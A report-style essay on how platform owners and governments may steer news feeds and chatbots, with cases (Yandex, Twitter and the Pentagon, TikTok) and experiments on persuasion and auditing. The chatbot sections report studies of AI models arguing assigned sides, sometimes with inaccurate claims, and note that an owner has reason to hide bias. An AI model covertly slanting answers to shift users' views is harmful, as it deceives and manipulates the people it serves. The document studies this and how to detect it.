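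Under Russia's law on news aggregators, in force since 1 January 2017, an aggregator is liable for spreading fake news unless the link leads to an outlet registered with the state (Wijermars, *Russia's law 'On News Aggregators'*, 2021). Yandex News, the country's largest aggregator, announced it would drop reports from unregistered outlets. An aggregator that is slow to delete a story at the media regulator's request risks a fine of 600,000 to 1 million rubles (about $9,000 to $15,000), according to Meduza's *The right stuff* (2019). Tatyana Isaeva, who had run Yandex News since 2012, resigned and predicted that far fewer alternative viewpoints would appear there.

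In 2017, Yandex's top stories failed to reflect the day's main news, and one critic said any explanation other than manual meddling on state orders was a lie. Yandex blamed a technical problem. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Yandex's algorithm chose stories by the popularity of the topic and the authority of the sources, and that the law had changed which sources it could use. If Yandex's account is true, the law distorted the news without anyone ordering a particular story removed.

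Simonov, Mikhailov and colleagues, in *Platform Power in News Aggregation*, combined archived copies of Yandex's front page from before and after the law with 12.3 million articles and traffic data. They estimated that an outlet filling all five top positions for a day gained about 380,000 visitors. According to the Harriman Institute (2025), Simonov also inferred from the stories cited that Yandex had adjusted its algorithm in response to the law.

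### Cooperation: Twitter and the US military

In July 2017 US Central Command, which directs military operations in the Middle East, asked Twitter to "whitelist" Arabic-language accounts that it used to amplify its messages. *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign*, a December 2022 report by the journalist Lee Fang, says that Twitter gave the accounts a tag that protected them from its automatic checks for spam and abuse and made them more likely to surface in trending topics. Some of the accounts later hid their connection to the military.

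The military was an outside operator, since its staff had to write the posts and run the accounts. Twitter shielded the accounts from the platform's own defences, a protection outsiders normally lack. At the same time, the company said publicly that it shut down state-backed influence operations.

Fang worked from internal documents at Twitter's office after Elon Musk bought the company and opened its records to journalists he chose. Musk had an interest in embarrassing the previous management, and Fang saw only part of the record. But the emails and tags are direct evidence of the exemption, and they describe a request that Twitter granted without a legal order.

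Four months before Fang's report, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the research firm Graphika had described well over 100 Pentagon-linked accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed for breaking their rules. DiResta, who worked on that study, reports in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) that the Pentagon's more recent campaigns buy advertisements instead. The ads reach millions of people, some of whom attach corrections or ask Grok about them.

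### Pressure: Murthy v. Missouri

Missouri, Louisiana and several individuals sued the Biden administration, claiming that it had turned private moderation into government censorship. They said officials had repeatedly demanded that social media companies remove posts, especially about COVID-19, and had backed these demands with hints of regulation. The government replied that officials may criticise companies and warn them about false information, and that the companies applied their own policies and often refused.

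A district judge sided with the states in 2023 and restricted officials' contacts with the companies. In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the case six to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown that the government probably caused the harm they complained of. The majority noted that platforms had begun to restrict such posts before the officials intervened. The dissenters thought at least one plaintiff had shown that White House pressure affected how Facebook treated her. The court did not decide whether the officials had coerced the companies or only tried to persuade them.

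In an August 2024 letter to Congress, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that senior officials had pressed Meta for months over COVID-19 posts, but that the decisions to remove posts were Meta's own. A company may remove posts because it fears the government, agrees with officials, or had already planned to, so the removals alone don't show why it acted.

In March 2026 the Trump administration settled the case. According to the Free Speech Center, the settlement permanently bars the agencies involved from coercing social media companies. The Missouri Attorney General's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* presented it as protection against "the Biden Administration's censorship regime". But DiResta's (2026) *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* stresses that the settlement contains no court finding or admission that such a regime existed. By then the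 two sides largely agreed about the past. When the Justice Department (2026) settled a related lawsuit in May, one of its senior officials said that government-encouraged censorship had "suppressed wide swaths of protected speech".

### The case against TikTok

American officials feared that China could command TikTok as it commands Douyin. Evidence that it had already done so came mostly from comparisons with other platforms. In 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online manipulation, compared the total number of posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. It read the lopsided ratios as a sign of likely deliberate suppression on TikTok.

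*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) summarises serious weaknesses in the comparison. The institute used lifetime totals for each platform, although Instagram is several years older. It did not adjust for the countries where each app is available or for users' ages, and it gave no margin of error. Critics responded with placebo hashtags, on subjects that a censor in Beijing would have no reason to suppress. If those are also scarce on TikTok, censorship is not needed to explain the gap. The placebo test weakens the institute's evidence but does not show that TikTok left China-related posts alone.

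In April 2024 the sell-or-ban bill that TikTok had urged its users to oppose became law, and ByteDance sued. The government argued that China could use the app to collect Americans' data and to secretly manipulate what they saw. The argument about manipulation was a prediction. The appeals court noted in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024) that the government had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The government relied instead on Chinese laws that oblige companies to help the state, on China's conduct elsewhere, and on evidence that ByteDance had censored content outside China at Beijing's demand. The court accepted this argument and upheld the law.

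Jameel Jaffer of the Knight First Amendment Institute objected that the ruling gave the government "sweeping power" to restrict Americans' access to foreign information and ideas, according to Tech Policy Press' *TikTok Loses Appeal on Challenge to Law Requiring its Sale*. His objection is strongest on manipulation. Every feed reflects somebody's choices, so a government that may ban a feed for its hidden choices could use that power against views it dislikes. The government answered that the law targeted a foreign adversary's control of the feed, whatever views the feed favoured, and that ByteDance could keep the app running by selling it.

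The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the TikTok law on 17 January 2025. It held that Congress would have passed the law because of concerns about data collection alone, so it did not decide whether the danger of covert manipulation would have been enough to justify it. The ruling therefore does not establish that China steered TikTok, or that a government may force a sale to prevent such steering.

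### The American joint venture

President Trump postponed enforcement of the law five times. On 22 January 2026 TikTok announced that a joint venture had taken over its American service. The law allows the president to approve a sale only if it leaves no "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". The deal nevertheless divides control of the app.

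| Part of the service | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Shares | ByteDance 19.9 percent; Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX 15 percent each; other investors the rest |
| The recommendation algorithm | ByteDance owns it and licenses it to the venture |
| Retraining and updating the algorithm | The venture, using American users' data |
| Servers | Oracle |
| Moderation rules | The venture |
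| Online shopping, advertising, marketing and links to the global app | ByteDance's American subsidiaries |

The investment firm Silver Lake emphasises that the venture has the authority to retrain the algorithm and that the algorithm is stored in Oracle's cloud. Fortune (2026) observed that the arrangement looks much like one ByteDance proposed years earlier. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* points out that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot unilaterally change how it works or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property.

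Retraining should remove some hidden preferences, because the model learns again which videos American users watch. But a boost or demotion may be written into separate rules that retraining doesn't change. In a May letter, Senator Ed Markey asked the venture whether it would retrain the whole system or parts of it, and whether ByteDance still monitored the code. Markey (2026) cited a Justice Department official who said in the 2024 case that TikTok had about two billion lines of code, which would take three years to review. The official also said that a review could not show whether a feature would serve commercial or malicious ends. Markey added that if ByteDance sent a harmful change inside an urgent security update, the venture would have to choose between checking it properly and protecting users quickly.

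In July, the Justice Department took a far more favourable view. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that the venture operated independently of ByteDance, so officials could use the app on government phones. The opinion interprets a statute. It relied for its facts on a letter from the venture's own general counsel and involved no inspection of the code.

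*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing, cites a former employee who says, by contrast, that the venture has too few engineers to run the app and depends on ByteDance's staff and software. The filing alleges that ByteDance employees, including some in China, help write searches of American user data and often receive the results. These allegations are untested, and the people making them have money at stake. Two hold shares in TikTok's competitors, and the former employee lost his job and owns ByteDance stock. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs had sued too late and had suffered no injury that a court could remedy. The case was still pending in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

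*Decoding the Legalese* (2026) reports that TikTok's 2024 privacy policy limited other companies in its corporate group to remote access to user data "as needed", and that the 2026 version dropped that limit. The new wording permits wider access but does not prove that anyone has used it.

### Did the risk leave or move?

Within days of the deal, users complained that they could not upload videos about ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, or send messages containing the word "Epstein". CBS News reported that Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor and a prominent critic of Trump, had announced a review of whether TikTok was censoring posts critical of the president. His office said it had confirmed instances of suppression. Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* reported that TikTok blamed a power outage. An outage should also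 disrupt posts on harmless subjects, so a fair test would have tried those at the same time.

In April, Ibrahim and Girmay looked for a lasting tilt in reach. They recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of Trump, Israel and Palestine, and immigration enforcement. When they compared whole accounts, they found no significant difference in reach on any subject. They found an enormous difference when they treated every hourly count as separate evidence, but hourly counts of one video are nearly identical. Using that same method, they also found a "significant" difference 95 percent of the time when they assigned accounts to sides at random.

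This is good evidence against heavy suppression of one side on Trump or on Israel and Palestine, but weaker evidence against a modest tilt. The test could rule out only a gap so large that an account on the favoured side would have greater reach than one on the other side in about three of every four pairings. Only 11 accounts posted about immigration enforcement, too few to judge. The researchers did not test subjects sensitive to China, or compare the feed before and after the sale.

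The joint venture probably narrowed China's means of influence, since ByteDance no longer holds a controlling stake or sets the moderation rules. It also gave the owners a reason to please the American president. His approval of the deal keeps the app legal, and the law sets a penalty of up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. Trump had also ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The department's letters assuring companies such as Apple, Google and Oracle that they could keep working with TikTok rested on what Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, calls a radical theory of presidential power. According to the lawsuit, several of the investors or their leaders had given money to Trump's political causes or done business with his family's companies.

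No published evidence shows that Trump or the investors ordered a change to the feed. But, as with Yandex, a company that depends on the government's goodwill may not need an order. The administration also now uses the platform. In August, *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the guidance that had kept TikTok off government devices, and Fox Business' *Trump Cabinet joins TikTok after DOJ clears platform for federal use* reported that most cabinet members were about to open official accounts.

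## Does steering a feed or a chatbot change what people think and do?

A boost, a ban or a government order changes what people see. To find out whether it also changes their opinions or votes, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds or chatbots and compare the groups afterwards. Steering changed opinions in some of these experiments, usually by small amounts. None of them tested a bias that an owner had secretly ordered for political ends.

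### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The experiment closest to the question took place on X in the summer of 2023, about nine months after Elon Musk bought the company. Users could choose between "For you", the feed that the ranking system assembles, and "Following", which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About three quarters of them had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

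Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up more conservative than those who stayed. Switching moved a combined index of the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of a group to about the 55th. Of those who switched, 25 percent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. Switchers were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president.

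Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. Neither turning it on nor turning it off changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts that people follow explain why the effect ran in only one direction. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had 20 percent more conservative posts, 3 percent more liberal posts and 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations. People who turned the algorithm on began to follow some of the conservative activists they saw there. As a result, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people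 who had never switched. People who later turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts and see their posts.

If this is right, an owner could bias a feed for a few weeks, restore it, and keep some of the effect. An investigator who then tested the ranking system would find nothing wrong.

The explanation fits the data, but other explanations are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and keener on news. The result held when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a wish for control. The finding about switching on comes from about 1,200 people, and the finding about whom they followed comes from only 556. The true shift in the index could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. Republicans and independents accounted for nearly all of it.

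The experiment also does not show whether anyone intended the algorithm's effects, because it only compared X's algorithm with no algorithm. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that such changes may be a by-product of a system that promotes whatever holds people's attention.

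### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. It came from a project in which Meta let outside academics test changes to Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

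Guess and colleagues (2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. But their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the algorithmic feed. Related experiments that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources found no effect on attitudes either.

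Meta has pointed to this research as a sign that its platforms influence politics less than many people assume, according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's “break glass” measures*. But the academics only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect on X either. They did not test the effect of switching it on for people who had never used it.

The comparison was also a problem. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had introduced 63 emergency changes to its feed around the time of the experiment. The changes were meant to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Users in the comparison group therefore had a stricter version of the algorithm than usual, and the original paper did not mention this.

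Guess and colleagues reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views across Facebook fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiment. A good part of the algorithm's apparent advantage may therefore have come from Meta's emergency measures. The exact amount is unknown because the two periods do not match exactly and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

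The criticism applies more strongly to the findings about what people saw than to those about what they thought. The emergency measures may have hidden an effect of the ordinary algorithm on attitudes, but nobody has shown that there was such an effect. Bagchi and colleagues also raise a problem for any research of this kind. Academics can register their plans in advance, but platforms do not register changes to their feeds, so a company that knew it was being studied could improve its algorithm until the study ended. They do not accuse Meta of doing so, and the false claims of voter fraud that followed the election gave it a clear reason for the measures.

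Leaving a platform altogether has had political effects in experiments. In 2018 people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. In 2020 deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold set in advance.

### Reordering the feed without the platform's help

A browser extension can change a feed without the company's permission. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 American users for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence, and marked the posts that had at least four.

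The researchers left everyone's feed alone for three days. For the next seven, the extension moved posts marked as hostile lower in some people's feeds, added about 11 more of them a day to other people's, and left the comparison groups' feeds unchanged. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that American partisans took about three years to drift that far apart. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more, but the difference was gone by the final survey.

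Participants knew they were in an experiment, but nearly three quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. This makes the study the closest published equivalent of an owner secretly tilting a feed. Eleven extra posts a day measurably changed how participants felt. But the researchers measured the change the day after the experiment ended, so it may have faded soon afterwards. The study also took place in the middle of an election campaign, among people whose feeds already contained some politics.

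*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with five alternative algorithms intended to reduce hostility on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of these or to the ordinary feeds from September 2024 to February 2025. One algorithm raised posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, another added news from credible outlets, and a third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. Together, the algorithms cut affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations, including a 1.5-degree fall in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

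Six months of treatment did not produce a larger change than Piccardi's one week, although the two teams altered the feeds in different ways. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people saw the usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made the same change itself, because the change would reach every device and people would adapt their posts to it. Time spent on X rose by about 20 seconds a day, while time on Facebook fell by about as much. Users would therefore not necessarily leave if an owner changed the ranking this much.

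A feed can also change what people believe about each other. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American partisans on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom feeds. One group got a feed ranked by engagement, as on the major platforms. The researchers argue that such a feed promotes hostile and moralising posts, which leads users to overestimate how much the two parties hate each other. A feed that gave less weight to extreme users cut exposure to toxic posts without spoiling people's enjoyment, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

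### Earlier experiments by Facebook and on search engines

The best evidence on actual votes still comes from Facebook's 2010 voting reminder, on which Jonathan Zittrain based his scenario. *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization* (Bond et al., *Nature*, 2012) compared about 60 million users who saw the reminder with friends' faces, some 600,000 who saw it without faces, and another 600,000 who saw nothing. The reminder raised turnout only when it showed friends' faces. The researchers could match only about six million users to voting records, which show whether people voted but not whom they voted for.

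In January 2012 Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, leaving out some of their friends' happy posts or some of the unhappy ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer happy posts then used fewer positive words in their own posts, by about one word in a thousand. The effect was tiny, and a change in wording does not prove a change in mood. The public outcry was about consent, because Facebook had relied on its general terms of use instead of asking the users.

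*The Search Engine Manipulation Effect* (2015), by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, describes five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the first experiments, Americans researched an Australian election on a mock search engine, which put pages favouring one candidate at the top for some people and pages favouring the rival at the top for others. The researchers reported that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more. That percentage is the growth in a candidate's support, so a candidate who went from 50 supporters to 60 would have gained 20 percent. Few participants noticed the bias when the researchers put one page for the other side near the top.

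Critics objected that Americans know little about Australian politicians and that the participants had no other source of information. In a real campaign, people also hear from friends, television and the candidates. The Indian experiment partly addresses this, because it studied undecided voters during the 2014 national election. But those voters also gave their answers immediately after a single search session. Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, replied that the company had never re-ranked results to manipulate its users. His reply left open whether such re-ranking would work.

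### Chatbots that argue for one side

A chatbot can answer objections, which a post cannot. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The typical model moved them by about nine points. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

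Most of the differences in persuasiveness between models came from choices the developer makes. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, and an owner could put that instruction in a system prompt. Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. But the methods that increased persuasiveness tended to reduce accuracy. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of methods, nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

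Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for candidates in three national elections. Before the 2024 US election, a conversation of about six minutes moved people's preference by nearly four points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Voting intentions changed less. After talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, 2.1 percent more of the participants said they would vote for her, and the gain for Trump from a chatbot that favoured him was 1.4 percent. Effects were larger in Canada, where a chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share by 7.2 points. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the gain fell to 2.5 points.

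Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign, in which an assistant's owner would be unlikely to announce that aim. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. An owner who wants to change minds therefore has a practical reason to hide the bias.

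Two experiments tested slanted AI models. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer. They argued for that answer more often and also leaned towards it in a survey afterwards. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues let people talk freely to a liberal, conservative or neutral model while they formed opinions on unfamiliar topics and divided up a city's budget. People moved towards the model's side even when it was not their own party's. Both experiments were short, and neither measured how long the change lasted. People probably also had few fixed views on the unfamiliar topics in Fisher's study.

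The newest study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares AI models with members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, even though the debaters had picked the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Coaching against the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slow as a person's, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

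The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which claims were accurate. Talking to the AI also affected donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

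Much of the change in opinion wore off. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and 2,782 gave new ratings. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People who had talked to the AI about the charity were no more generous than the others when they got another chance to donate about four and a half months later. One conversation therefore has a small lasting effect, but a person may talk to the same assistant every day, and no experiment has measured the effect of months of slightly slanted answers.

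Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign can use the same AI, the company that supplies it has the advantage, because it decides which positions its models will argue for. They also doubt that the conditions of their experiments are easy to reproduce. Participants were paid volunteers who talked politics for a median of 14 minutes, which few people do with a chatbot unprompted.

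### How outside operations compare

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues studied an operation run from outside the platform. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 campaign and collected the posts in their timelines. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the Russian posts, and strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats and independents did. The researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

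This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because nobody assigned the Russian posts at random. It covers only Twitter and leaves out the Democratic Party emails that Russian military intelligence stole and leaked. But four posts a day, mostly shown to people who already supported Trump, seem unlikely to have changed many votes.

Facebook's records from 2020 show a similar pattern. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 49 networks that Meta had removed, some political and some run for profit. The networks reached at least 37 million American Facebook users, or 15 percent of the total, but supplied only 0.3 percent of the political content those users saw before the election. Three networks accounted for over 70 percent of the people reached, largely because ordinary users reshared their posts. The study did not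 measure opinions or include networks that Meta never caught.

The 49 networks' posts drew 175 million views on Facebook in nearly eight months. The owner in the earlier example, who gained 50 million views a day, would pass that total within four days. At 25 posts per user instead of 100, the owner would need two weeks.

Outside operators can write text as persuasive as an owner's, but they lack an owner's audience. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that messages from openly available models changed people's views on policies such as a carbon tax. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model until it was as persuasive as a much larger commercial one.

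The owner's records of what each user likes may help less with persuasion than one would expect. In those experiments, information about the individual made a chatbot less than one point more persuasive, whichever method the researchers used. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An owner's data would therefore be more useful for deciding whom to reach than what to say to them.

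### From opinions to votes

A small average effect can still decide a close election. The estimate below is for a hypothetical US presidential election in which the owner of X tilts its feed for the last seven weeks of the campaign and a chatbot company separately tilts its assistant. Several of the numbers are guesses, so the result is only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

The feed estimate starts from the shift of 0.12 standard deviations measured on X. If opinions follow a bell curve and the line between two sides runs through the middle, the share of people that a small shift moves across the line equals the shift times the height of the curve at its centre, about 0.4. That gives 0.12 × 0.4 = 0.048, or nearly 5 percent, close to the changes of 5 to 7 points on individual questions. But party loyalties did not move in the experiment, and a vote is harder to change than an opinion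 about Ukraine. The estimate therefore assumes that only a tenth of that share, about 0.5 percent of people, change their vote.

The chatbot estimate is based on the 2 percent change in voting intentions that Lin and colleagues found for Harris, and the assumption that 40 percent of it lasts until polling day, the share that remained after a month in the British follow-up.

| Step | Tilted feed | Tilted chatbot |
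|---|---|---|
| People within reach | 54 million American adults use X | 12 million: 8 percent of 150 million voters use chatbots for election information |
| Those with enough exposure | Half use X often: 27 million | One in ten has a six-minute political conversation with this chatbot: 1.2 million |
| Those who vote | 60 percent: 16.2 million | All, since the first step counts only voters |
| Those whose vote changes | 0.5 percent: 81,000 | 2 percent: 24,000 |
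| Those still changed on polling day | All, because the tilt continues: 81,000 | 40 percent: 9,600 |
| Those in a state with 3 percent of the country's voters | 2,430 | 288 |

The figure of 54 million users comes from a Pew Research Center survey cited by Science Media Centre Spain. If every changed vote is taken from the rival, the gap between the candidates changes by 4,860 votes for the feed and 576 for the chatbot, twice the numbers in the last row. George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes in 2000. Neither tilt would change the result in a state where the winner leads by 100,000.

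These figures probably overstate the effect. The 0.5 percent in the feed column matters most, and its true value could be zero, since the experiment measured no votes and found no change in partisanship. The shift came from turning the algorithm on, but most X users already have it on, and a further tilt might do less. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift to the right, and many of them would have voted Republican anyway. People in the chatbot experiment knew they were in a study and said how they would vote within minutes of the conversation, which is easier than voting that way weeks later. Rival campaigns would also respond, and voters would hear from many other sources.

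Some of the assumptions could be too cautious. The feed experiment lasted seven weeks, but an owner can tilt a feed for years, and accounts that people follow because of the tilt stay in their feeds. Journalists and politicians use X heavily, so a story the feed promotes may reach people who have never opened the app. An owner could also concentrate the tilt on the few states where the race is close, which would cost no more than a nationwide tilt.

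## How could anyone outside detect an owner's steering?

An owner who biased a feed in a few close states would leave very little evidence for outsiders to find. Operators who don't own the platform, by contrast, leave logins, payments and prompts with the companies whose services they use, which is how OpenAI was able to read Dark Clark's progress reports.

An owner needs none of those services. The steering may be one number in a settings file that only employees can open, and the company under suspicion holds any record of who requested or approved it.

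Users cannot detect steering by comparing feeds, because everyone's feed is different anyway. An investigator would need the counterfactual feed to prove it, meaning what the same user would have seen at the same moment without the steering. Only the company can produce that, by rerunning its ranking system with the change switched off, so outsiders have to find a substitute.

Messages that a platform sends to only one group, such as a damaging story about a candidate that goes only to undecided voters, are even harder to detect. Epstein, Tyagi and Wang (2023), in *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages*, measured the effect of such messages in four experiments with 2,133 eligible US voters. They warn that such influence can leave no paper trail, though the company would probably have a list of recipients.

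### Test accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts with set behaviour and record what the platform shows them. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 such accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, around the US presidential election. Thirty followed left-leaning news outlets and leading Democrats, 30 right-leaning outlets and leading Republicans, 30 a balanced mix, and 30 followed nobody. A program read each account's "For you" feed four times a day and collected 9.79 million posts. The left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more of their own side than the balanced accounts did. The accounts that followed nobody got a feed that leaned right.

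In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created three pairs of TikTok users. Each pair had a supposed minor and a supposed adult with the same interests, gender and location, so any consistent difference between their feeds should come from how TikTok treats age. TikTok did not match formal advertisements to the minors' interests, but it did match videos in which creators promoted products. Auditors could use similar pairs to check whether a platform treats users in one state differently from users in another.

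Such pairs would not reveal a tilt that applies to everyone. That leaves the right-leaning feed of Ye's new accounts ambiguous. If X fills an empty account's feed with whatever is most popular, and right-leaning posts are popular on X, the feed will lean right even if no one ordered it to. Boosting right-leaning accounts would produce the same result.

The accounts also behave unlike most people. Ye and colleagues had theirs follow only media and political accounts and never like or reply to anything, so that differences in behaviour would not blur the comparison. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, let 20 accounts grow more naturally during the 2022 US midterm campaign. Each began by following one Senate candidate, then added accounts that those it followed had retweeted or that Twitter suggested. Twitter's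 restrictions left the data for two accounts incomplete. A platform that recognises test accounts could also leave them running and show them an untilted feed, which would be worse for the auditors than a ban.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) had an AI model decide which videos their 68 accounts would watch, like and bookmark. On US politics, the feeds drifted towards videos opposed to the right, whereas earlier audits had found that TikTok pushed users to the right. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the drift. The audits may all be correct, since they tested different accounts in different months on a system that TikTok can change at any time. But if results vary this much without any known steering, a single audit that finds a tilt is weak evidence of steering by the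 owner.

### Feeds from real users

Researchers can avoid the problem of artificial accounts through data donation, in which real users hand over a record of what a platform showed them. A browser extension can collect the record automatically, and on X it can save a person's chronological and algorithmic feeds at nearly the same moment.

Smitha Milli and colleagues collected such pairs of feeds from 806 Americans between 11 and 27 February 2023. By chance, Twitter engineers multiplied the ranking scores of Elon Musk's tweets during this period, after the Super Bowl. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) later used the data in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to study which accounts gained from the algorithm. They compared 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Musk's tweets appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic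 feeds of 179. Tweets from Joe Biden's official account, the next most widely seen, appeared in the chronological feeds of 74 people and the algorithmic feeds of 68.

That is what one would expect if Platformer's report of the boost is right. But Musk's was also the account that most participants followed, and ranking systems favour popular accounts. Without the leaked documents, nobody could have known how much of his gain came from the multiplier.

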